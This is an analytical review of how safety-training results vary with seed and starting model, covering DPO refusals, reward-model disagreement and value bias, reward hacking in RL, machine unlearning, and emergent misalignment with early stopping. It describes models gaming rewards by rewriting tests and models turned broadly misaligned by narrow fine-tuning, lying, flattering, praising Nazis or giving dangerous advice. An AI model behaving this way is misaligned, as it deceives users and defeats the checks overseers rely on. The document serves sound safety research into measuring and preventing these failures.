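The comparison between methods also needs some caution, because the researchers may have used a lighter set-up for DPO, such as training fewer weights. The DPO runs used about 30% to 55% as much memory as the supervised runs, although DPO normally needs more because of its frozen copy of the model. But all three DPO runs used less memory, so a lighter set-up can't easily explain why Qwen responded so much more than the others.

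Qwen's 88.7% also makes DPO look cleaner than it was, because about 24% of that model's responses contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. Excluding those questions only lowers the gain from 54 to 51 points, but a user who gets a refusal and a guess in the same reply hasn't received a reliable warning. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had the same problem, with up to a third of responses mixed.

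### Reward models that differ only by seed

RLHF has a further source of variation that DPO lacks, because the reward model is itself a trained network. Developers usually build it from a language model and train it so that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = logistic(reward of A − reward of B)

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the random seed affects the result. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes. They then trained each model five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

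The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out preference data. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between summaries with 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. But when each model chose the best of 16 candidate answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time.

RLHF made the reward models disagree more. As the language model learned to score well on one reward model, its answers moved away from the data on which the reward models agreed. The correlations between their scores fell most when *λ* was low and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The fine-tuning seed mattered less, as in Chang and colleagues' later work on jailbreaks.

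An obvious remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries using either one reward model or a group of five, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in their pretraining seed.

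Averaging reward models doesn't correct mistakes they share. In the experiments on helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. After RLHF, lists made up around 50% of answers for three of the five individual reward models, and also for the average of all five. In this case, a quirk that was strong in some seeds carried over into the combined reward.

### Reward models from different families

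More recent work compares model families instead of seeds, which makes the differences easier to interpret. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examined how the models scored every possible one-word answer.

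Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, and the Llama version still scored "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any reward training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. They compared only two model families, so the result can't show how much other pairs would differ, and a preference for one word over another is far from a safety failure. But the result means that two developers can use the same preference data and still train towards different goals.

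*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a related bias: reward models slightly prefer text written by their own base model. A study that trains several language models against one shared reward model would miss all of this variation between reward models. To include it, the study could give each language model a reward model built on its own base.

### Reward hacking that starts at different times

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check a program. Whether it appears can depend on the training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters were trained on programming problems with a loophole in the reward. The runs covered 33 recipes, which varied the model size, problem order, learning rate and number of answers per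 problem.

The researchers recorded the training step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Repeated runs of one recipe reached that point at such different times that the median of five runs differed from the median of another five by 24% on average. The researchers also could not predict the timing from how often a model hacked before training, since some models that rarely hacked at first soon learned to.

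When only some seeds go wrong, the others may just be slower to fail. Suppose three runs of a recipe, each with a different seed, would start hacking at steps 100, 140 and 180. A team that stops at step 150 will report that two seeds hack and one is safe, though the third would have started hacking 30 steps later. To tell a safe run from a slow one, the team has to keep training past the point where the others failed.

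In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train long enough for reward hacking to stabilize and report the share of ten seeds for which the model hacks.

Earlier training can also determine which models are vulnerable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduces an environment in which some models learned to exploit a flawed reward through reinforcement learning alone and others did not. A small proportion of bad examples in supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the others exploit it too. As with the OLMo branches, a small amount of text from an earlier stage changed how a model responded to the same reward.

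There is little published evidence on how much RLHF results vary between seeds in large models. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues trained models of at most four billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues used older and mostly smaller ones. A commercial developer may complete only one full RLHF run for a release, and a good result from one run is weak evidence about the recipe. If three runs in ten led to reward hacking, a single run would have a 70% chance of avoiding it.

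## Does unlearning work from every starting model?

The unlearning methods that researchers have tried on many starting models don't work equally well on all of them. Models that differ only in their training seed or the order of their training can respond very differently to the same procedure. Some newer methods have given much steadier results, but their developers measured this by repeating the unlearning from one checkpoint rather than from different starting models.

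### Retraining as the standard

A developer may need to remove something a model has learned because a privacy law requires it, because the data was under copyright, or because the knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. The surest method is to train again from scratch on the retain set alone, since a model that never saw the forget set can't have learned from it. An approximate method succeeds if its result behaves like that retrained model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call this retrain equivalence and define it as an average squared difference between the two models' predictions that is below some small tolerance. (They are a different team from the one behind SafeEvo.)

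Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that there is often no retrained model to use as a standard in the cases that matter most for safety. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge that a model had picked up in pretraining. They had no retrained model to compare with, so they used 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on a four-option test.

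The retrained model is also an inexact standard, because retraining with different seeds produces a range of models. Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs on identical data had noticeably different weak points.

### How three methods work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Each step changes the weights so that the answers in the forget set become less likely. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and enough steps will ruin the model.

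Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. If *p* is the probability that the model assigns to a forget-set answer and *p*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, the loss is

loss = −(2/*β*) × log logistic(−*β* × log(*p* / *p*₀))

This loss resembles DPO with only the rejected answer. At the start, it pushes *log p* down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With *β* = 1, the push falls to about 2% of that strength when *p* reaches a hundredth of *p*₀. SimNPO, a simpler version, doesn't use the frozen copy.

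Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. For each weight, it computes an importance score on a dataset:

importance = average over the examples of (slope of the loss with respect to the weight)²

SSD then divides a weight's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set, and shrinks the weight towards zero if the ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, SSD shrinks a weight that scores 0.5 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set, because the ratio is 25. It leaves a weight with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 unchanged, because that weight also matters for the retain set.

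### Seventy-five starting models

Lanyon and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, from scratch with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. In two scenarios the classifier had to forget a whole class of pictures, and in a third it had to forget a sub-class within a broader class. Each scenario used five different classes. Unlearning should lower accuracy on test pictures of the forgotten class without lowering it on the remaining classes, so the team measured both.

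The table gives the ICC, the share of variance that comes from the starting model. Random Labels trains the model on the forget set with random wrong labels, Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an incompetent network on that set, and UNSIR damages the model with noise and then repairs it.

| Method | Whole class, forget accuracy | Whole class, retain accuracy | Sub-class, forget accuracy | Sub-class, retain accuracy |
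|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Labels | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| UNSIR | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| SSD, original code | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| SSD, corrected code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether to repeat unlearning on one model or to test several starting models depends on the method. With Random Labels on sub-classes, forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs on one model and 2.7 points between models, so unlearning a single model repeatedly would reveal most of the variation. With UNSIR on whole classes, the standard deviation was 4.8 points between runs and 6.2 points between models, so testing only one starting model would miss more than half of the variance.

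The ICC is a share of the variation, so it doesn't show how large the variation is. LFSSD, a variant of SSD also run with corrected code, had an ICC of 1 for retain accuracy on whole classes, yet the standard deviation between starting models was only a quarter of a point, which is too small to justify testing 75 models.

Lanyon and colleagues also tested search-ranking models that ten clients had trained jointly. They ran unlearning once on each of ten starting models and ten times on one starting model. The results varied much more across the ten models than across the ten runs on one model.

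### The method that looks perfectly stable

The corrected SSD code has no random step, so ten runs on one model would give a standard deviation of zero, the best in the table. But when SSD was used to forget a whole class, accuracy on that class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across the 75 starting models. In the variance split described earlier, all of this variance is between starting models.

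Researchers tend to make this problem worse by running a deterministic method once, on one model, and reporting the result without an error bar. They see no reason to repeat the run, since the result would be the same.

Most of the 21-point variation must be real rather than test-set noise of the kind that Jordan found in image classifiers. CIFAR-100, one of the two datasets, has 100 test pictures per class, and independent mistakes on 100 pictures produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

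### What the corrected code changed

SSD should have been deterministic from the start, but its published code had a mistake. The importance score is an average of squared slopes. The code instead averaged the slopes within each batch of examples, then squared those averages.

If four examples have slopes of 3, 3, −3 and −3, the correct score is 9. If the two positive examples share one batch and the two negative ones share another, the batch averages are 3 and −3, and the code also gives 9. If each batch has one positive and one negative example, both averages are 0 and so is the score. The score depends on how the seed shuffles the data, which is why the original SSD varied between runs on the same model.

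Lanyon and colleagues fixed this and repeated the experiment. The table shows the standard deviation between starting models, in percentage points, calculated from the average variances they report.

| Measure | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole class, forget accuracy | 0.3 | 21.3 |
| Whole class, retain accuracy | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Sub-class, forget accuracy | 2.5 | 17.2 |
| Sub-class, retain accuracy | 4.8 | 0.8 |

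They conclude that the correction made SSD more stable across training seeds, which is true of retain accuracy, especially on sub-classes, but forget accuracy became far less stable. SSD forgot a whole class almost equally well from every starting model with the original code, but with the correct formula it seems to forget the class in some models and leave much of it in others.

The likely reason is the threshold. The team kept the original settings and says they need retuning. A threshold that suits the distorted scores may be too strict for the correct ones, so SSD shrinks too few weights in some models. The 21 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much a well-tuned SSD would vary. They are better evidence of how fragile a tuned setting can be, since changing one line of arithmetic made SSD's previously reliable forgetting depend on the starting model.

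### Five Llama models

There is less evidence on language models. TOFU is a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, so a model can know the answers only from fine-tuning on it. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU with five seeds, then applied several unlearning methods once to each of the five models. With some methods, including gradient ascent, the results spanned nearly the full range of possible scores.

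They take this as confirmation that the starting model matters. It may well matter, but the experiment can't establish that, because one unlearning run per model isn't enough to separate the effect of the fine-tuning seed from the effect of the unlearning seed.

One of the two measures, "forget quality", could also vary widely even if unlearning were perfect. It is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on the forget set have the same distribution. In the textbook case of two independent samples from identical distributions, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The spread in the other measure, which tracks what the model can still do, is therefore better evidence of a real difference.

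All five models began from the same released Llama, so the training seed affects only the fine-tuning on TOFU. Models from separate pretraining runs might differ more. A larger test would take little time, since each fine-tuning run took about ten minutes.

### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues argue that no "local" unlearning method, meaning one that uses only the forget set, can succeed from every starting model, even if the models all learned from the same data. Local methods include gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO.

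Training on the same two datasets in a different order can leave a model with different weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Training on dataset A moves the weight halfway to 1, and training on dataset B moves it halfway to 0. If the model learns A and then B, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.25. If it learns B and then A, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

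Now a developer wants both models to forget A. The target weight is 0, because retraining on B alone would leave it there. Gradient ascent on A pushes the weight away from 1, and in this example each step multiplies its distance from 1 by 1.1. The model that learned A first starts at a distance of 0.75 and reaches the target after three steps. The model that learned A last starts at a distance of 0.5 and needs about seven. If the developer takes three steps, the A-last model's weight is still 0.33. After seven steps, the A-first model's weight has overshot to −0.46. The gap between the two models grows by 10% with every step, so gradient ascent amplifies the difference caused by training order.

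Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, the difference after *t* steps is

Δₜ = (*I* + *M*)ᵗ Δ₀, with *M* = (2*η*/*k*) *X*ᵀ*X*

where *X* holds the *k* inputs in the forget set, *I* is the identity matrix and *η* is the step size. Along the directions that the forget inputs span, multiplying by (*I* + *M*) enlarges the difference, so it grows exponentially. In all other directions *M* is zero and the difference stays as it was. The team shows that two training orders almost surely leave some difference in the directions that grow. The retrained model is a single target, so after enough steps at least one of the two models must be further from it than any tolerance allows.

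In the one-weight example, the developer could rescue both models by stopping each at a different step. That generally fails when a model has many weights, because different directions grow at different speeds and some never change.

The theorem's result holds only "after enough steps" of gradient ascent. Long gradient ascent wrecks every model, and practitioners stop well before that. The theorem also assumes a linear model, and language models aren't linear. The case for practical concern therefore rests on the experiments.

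### Four orders of the same training

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in that order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. The team then applied unlearning to the refusals. This makes a model less safe, so a developer would not want to do it except as a test of unlearning.

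The table shows how far gradient ascent lowered the log probability of refusal phrases after one pass through the data. A fall of 1 means the phrases became about 2.7 times less likely. The two largest models were trained with a lower learning rate, so results can only be compared fairly within a row.

| Base model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
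| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

In every row, the model that learned the refusals last forgot them least. The same was true in 13 of the 15 combinations of base model and unlearning method. The team calls this a recency effect, and the one-weight model behaves the same way. Recency is therefore close to a known trait that identifies the models on which unlearning fails, but a developer can check for it only with a record of how the model was trained.

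For Qwen2.5 14B, unlearning made refusal phrases more likely when the refusals came last. The average score over the four orders would still look healthy, at 0.8. The score covers the exact phrase that the team unlearned and 20 rewordings, so one possible explanation is that probability moved from the unlearned phrase to the rewordings.

Side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on GSM8K changed by between −22.5 and +5.9 points. A test before unlearning could not always have predicted the outcome. In two of the Llama models, versions with nearly identical predictions on the relevant prompts diverged within a few steps, much as the OLMo branches did under preference training.

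The main weakness is that almost every result comes from a single run, because the full set of experiments was expensive. The team repeated the unlearning with four seeds only for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For that model, the curves for different orders were distinct at first, but the spread between seeds widened with every step. The recency effect appears in so many combinations that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but individual numbers for the larger models are less reliable.

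In a smaller experiment on a failure that matters more for safety, Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. The model lost only that wording in four of the orders, but it lost both in the two orders in which it had learned the targeted wording first. If the order made no difference, two orders picked at random would match that pattern one time in 15, so this is only a hint, though it fits the recency effect. A test that checked only for the unlearned wording would have passed all six models, including the four that kept the other unsafe wording.

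None of this rules out successful unlearning in general. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that also use the retain set, or to training schemes that prepare for later unlearning. SSD compares the forget set with the retain set, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But Lanyon and colleagues found that SSD can still depend heavily on the starting model.

### Steady results from one checkpoint

Two newer methods look far more reliable. Tang and Khanna introduce CLReg, an extra loss term that pushes a model's internal representations of forget-set examples away from those of retain-set examples. They added it to SimNPO on a Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on TOFU. Over three seeds, it raised a combined score for forgetting and remaining ability (from 0 to 1) by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If that spread applied to new models, a developer could expect nearly the same gain on each one.

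But the three runs began from the same public checkpoint, so the 0.003 measures only random variation between unlearning runs. When Tang and Khanna changed the starting model, the gain was 0.050 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.045 for Llama 3.1 8B, about half the gain for the 3B model. They attribute the difference to SimNPO alone having made the 3B model forget too little, which left CLReg more to correct. The 3B gain may also depend on the checkpoint. The paper's main results imply a gain of 0.073 for that model and seem to start from a different fine-tuned copy, though other details of the set-up may have changed as well.

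CLReg raised the score in all 25 combinations of unlearning method and benchmark, but the gains varied widely, from 0.004 to 0.326. Tang and Khanna tuned CLReg separately for each combination, choosing from up to 20 settings on most benchmarks. This tuning alone could explain the smallest gains, but not the larger ones.

In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks anywhere in an answer instead of adding one word after another. Their method, EMDU, trains the model to respond to a forget-set question as a frozen copy would if it could see neither the question nor the answer. They measured how much of the correct answer each model could still reproduce. Across three unlearning seeds, this score fell from 0.822 to 0.027 ± 0.005 in LLaDA-8B and from 0.931 to 0.000 ± 0.000 in Dream-7B. On the retain set, the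 standard deviations were 0.008 and 0.018.

Again, all three runs on each model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the rival methods had one seed each. Dream's zero is also less informative because the model returned an empty answer to 99% of the forget-set questions, and a score can't vary once it has reached the floor. Still, EMDU removed nearly all of the target answers from both LLaDA and Dream, which come from different developers. The side effects differed, with the score for general world knowledge rising slightly in LLaDA, from 0.840 to 0.871, and falling in Dream, from 0.853 to 0.725.

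EMDU may depend less on the starting model than gradient ascent does. Gradient ascent pushes models away from a point, which widens any differences between them, while EMDU moves a model towards a fixed set of predictions, which tends to narrow them. Garber and Tirer could test this by fine-tuning several starting checkpoints with different seeds and running unlearning on each one more than once.

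Repeated runs from a single checkpoint are still useful. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that published durability results for two safeguards did not hold across repeated runs.

### Ten seeds on photographs of faces

Andreou, Lanyon and two colleagues (2026), who also ran the 75-seed study, did change the starting model in *SUPREME*. They built a software framework for unlearning experiments and tried it on photographs of 105 celebrities. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch with ten seeds and used the same ten to fine-tune a vision transformer (ViT), a larger network already pretrained by others. They then made each model unlearn either one celebrity or a random 0.1% of the photographs.

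The table shows the accuracy of the unlearned models minus that of retrained models, in percentage points (zero is ideal), with the standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Method and model | One celebrity, forget accuracy | One celebrity, retain accuracy | Random photographs, forget accuracy | Random photographs, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Labels, ResNet18 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.6 ± 0.1 | −48.9 ± 34.0 | −4.6 ± 20.1 |
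| Random Labels, ViT | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | −76.7 ± 11.9 | 1.3 ± 0.1 |
| SSD, ResNet18 | 2.0 ± 6.2 | −9.1 ± 7.4 | −75.0 ± 19.5 | −80.0 ± 23.8 |
| SSD, ViT | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −2.4 ± 1.0 | −55.0 ± 38.0 | −54.1 ± 45.6 |

Across the same ten starting ViT models, SSD was dependable at removing a celebrity but very unpredictable on the other task. A team that tested only celebrity removal would not have seen this unpredictability.

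Part of the spread in forget accuracy is noise, because 0.1% of the collection is only about 18 photographs. But independent mistakes on 18 photographs would give a standard deviation of at most 12 points, well below the observed 38. The small number of photographs can't explain the drop in test accuracy, which is measured on the whole test set. The starting models alone don't explain that drop either, because three other methods applied to the same ten ViTs left test accuracy within about 1.5 points of the retrained models, with standard deviations of at most 0.5.

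Probably none of the ten models had a drop close to the average of 54 points. If SSD had lowered accuracy by 90 points in six of them and left the other four unchanged, the mean would be −54 and the standard deviation about 46, almost exactly the reported figures. The mean and standard deviation don't prove that the models split into two groups, but because accuracy has a limited range, a spread this wide means that few models could have been near the middle. LFSSD, the variant of SSD, lowered the ViTs' accuracy by 91 points on average with a standard deviation of only 7, so a drop of about 90 points was clearly possible.

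Low variation can also mean that a method fails every time, as UNSIR did on the ResNet18 models. It left them 89 points more accurate on the celebrity they were meant to forget than retrained models were, with a standard deviation of 2.

In each run, Andreou and colleagues used the same seed for the training, the random steps of the unlearning method and the choice of photographs to forget. We therefore can't tell from the ten seeds whether a poor result came from the starting model or the set of photographs. The framework accepts a separate seed for each stage, so another team could find out without writing new code.

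## Which models become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and does early stopping save them all?

Whether a model becomes broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning depends on the training data as well as the model. In the largest comparison so far, fine-tuning on insecure code made only two of 12 open models significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected all 12. Early stopping, which ends fine-tuning before the misalignment appears, worked for most of the affected runs in the code experiment with little downside, but it failed for some of them and mostly failed on the medical data.

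### A side effect of insecure code

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model acquires from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. A model can also lose refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, but that is a different problem because the user has to ask for something harmful.

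According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), broad misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the user in the training examples wanted insecure code for teaching.

The best-known figure from the original work, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

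### Twelve models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families on 5,400 coding examples, using LoRA. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated this with a second seed. (One model has results for only one seed.) Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is then

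shift = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code)

A positive shift means the insecure code did harm beyond what fine-tuning on any code would do. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant shift.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
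| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | none | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
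| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |

Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one.

The mean shift over the 12 models is 0.72, but only Qwen3-30B-Base is within 0.3 points of it, and that model's two runs gave 0.34 and 1.00. DeepSeek-V3.1 contributes 43% of the total, and without it the mean falls to 0.45. The median, 0.25, describes the less affected models fairly well but, as in the ten-model example, doesn't show how large the worst model's shift is.

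The starting model matters much more than the seed here. For the 11 models with two runs, the variance formula gives an ICC of about 0.84, or 0.72 without DeepSeek-V3.1. Still, two runs on the same model typically differ enough (a standard deviation of about 0.5 points) to change whether a borderline model counts as affected. A team that ran one seed per model would have found two affected models with the first seed and five with the second.

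### Size and starting alignment

Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models shifted more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and shift. That calculation includes GPT-4o, which shifted by 2.38 points. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

The estimate makes little difference. The correlation is about 0.79 using the shifts in the table and GPT-4o's (it is unclear why the published figure is lower), and 0.83 without GPT-4o. However, the result depends on the few largest models. Among the nine models with at most 120 billion parameters, the correlation is about 0.3, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. Two of the other four models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so they are hardly independent evidence about size.

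The ranking of models by size also depends on how one counts parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, which makes it smaller than Llama-3.1-70B if one counts only the parameters in use.

The other reported predictor is how aligned a model was before fine-tuning. Models that started with higher alignment scores saw their scores fall more after training on insecure code (*r* = −0.60). But the starting score hardly predicts the difference between the effects of training on insecure and secure code (*r* = −0.15). It therefore seems to predict how much fine-tuning in general lowers a model's score, perhaps because a higher score has more room to drop. No one has yet tested either predictor on a new set of models.

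### Different data, different models

Which models are affected depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned. Part of this increase may not be emergent, since some of the 240 sentences are about human safety, which is close to what the medical data taught.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, remove test questions on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, once each, and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination. For each kind they computed

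susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over everything, susceptibility was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.197 and 0.236 for four other models, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility to emergent misalignment, but their models had only 4 to 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't check for a jump above 200 billion. Llama-3.3-70B was the second most susceptible model in their ranking, yet it showed no emergent misalignment when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned it on insecure code, so a model that passes with one dataset may not be safe with another.

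The two models at the bottom of the ranking may not be resistant either. One dataset directly teaches models to make up facts and another teaches them to flatter the user, and the benchmark measures both behaviors. On made-up facts, six of the models shifted by between 0.48 and 0.995, but Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.010 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.000. Their shifts on flattery were almost as small. This check is coarse because it used only 23 and 71 questions, all on subjects absent from the training data. But it suggests that the two models barely learned the bad behavior, so they had little to generalize from.

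The fine-tuning method may explain why Qwen3.8-27B did not become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues point out that LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. With another method or a higher learning rate, the same model might become misaligned. Ministral, at the other end of the ranking, lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its misalignment score of 0.565 may reflect incompetence.

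The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote datasets of harmful or odd advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data before fine-tuning. Insecure code is therefore a mild test, and the figure of two models in 12 is not good evidence that fine-tuning on advice is safe.

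### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy is to stop fine-tuning early. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and tested each one for misalignment and for the skill being trained, which in this experiment was writing insecure code. They counted as safe the latest checkpoint whose shift in misalignment was not statistically significant. The table covers the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment.

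| Model | Seed | Latest "safe" step, of 40 | Share of the coding skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

Early stopping kept 93% of the skill on average, which is a good result for such a simple method. But Qwen3-235B kept 96.6% with one seed and only 75.1% with the other. The stopping point also changed from step 24 to step 12, so a developer who reused the first run's stopping point for the second would have released a misaligned model. Because the stopping point can change between runs, early stopping requires testing every run as it trains.

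Whether early stopping works also depends on the kind of harm. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the analysis with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and found that 13 runs had become significantly less truthful. Early stopping prevented this in 11 of them while keeping an average of 99% of the skill. In the other two, the model became less truthful before it had learned much, so DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had to stop at 5.9% of the skill and Llama-3.1-70B at 0%. Including these two lowers the average to 84%.

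Both failures depended on the seed. With the other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base kept 100% of the skill and Llama-3.1-70B kept 93.2%, so retraining with a different seed might have avoided them. The failed DeepSeek run is also the one in the table above with a "safe" checkpoint at step 36. Someone who tested only for misalignment would have accepted that checkpoint, although the last checkpoint to pass the truthfulness test was at step 3.

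OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This cut the shift from 2.38 to 0.56 points and kept 97.7% of the skill. The remaining shift is larger than the full shift in seven of the 12 open models.

### A "safe" checkpoint can still be harmful

A large shift may not be statistically significant if the measurement is noisy. With their first seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base shifted by 1.34 points, which counts as no effect (*p* = 0.205), while Qwen3-235B shifted by 1.02 points, which counts as emergent misalignment (*p* < 0.001). The analysis of early stopping did not include the DeepSeek run, even though its measured harm was larger.

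The noise in the DeepSeek run is surprisingly high. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so the difference between two averages of 720 completions has a standard error of at most

√(5²/720 + 5²/720) ≈ 0.26

A shift of 1.34 would then be five standard errors from zero, but *p* = 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1.1. If the test treated each completion as one data point, at least one of the two copies had fewer than about 50 usable completions. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that contained code, which may explain the low count.

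A checkpoint can also pass as safe even though the model has shifted. By the end of its second run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had shifted by 2.29 points (*p* = 0.010), which implies a standard error of about 0.9. If the measurement at step 36 was equally noisy, any shift below about 1.7 points would have passed as safe. It seems unlikely that the model was unharmed at step 36 but had shifted by more than two points four steps later.

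Testing more checkpoints raises the chance that a harmful one passes. If the test detects a harmful shift 80% of the time, a single harmful checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing. If the last four checkpoints are all harmful and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

A stricter rule would set a limit on acceptable harm, say half a point, and accept a checkpoint only if the whole confidence interval for the shift lies below that limit. Noisy measurements would then make a checkpoint less likely to pass. The first DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run would clearly fail, since its interval extends to about 3.4.

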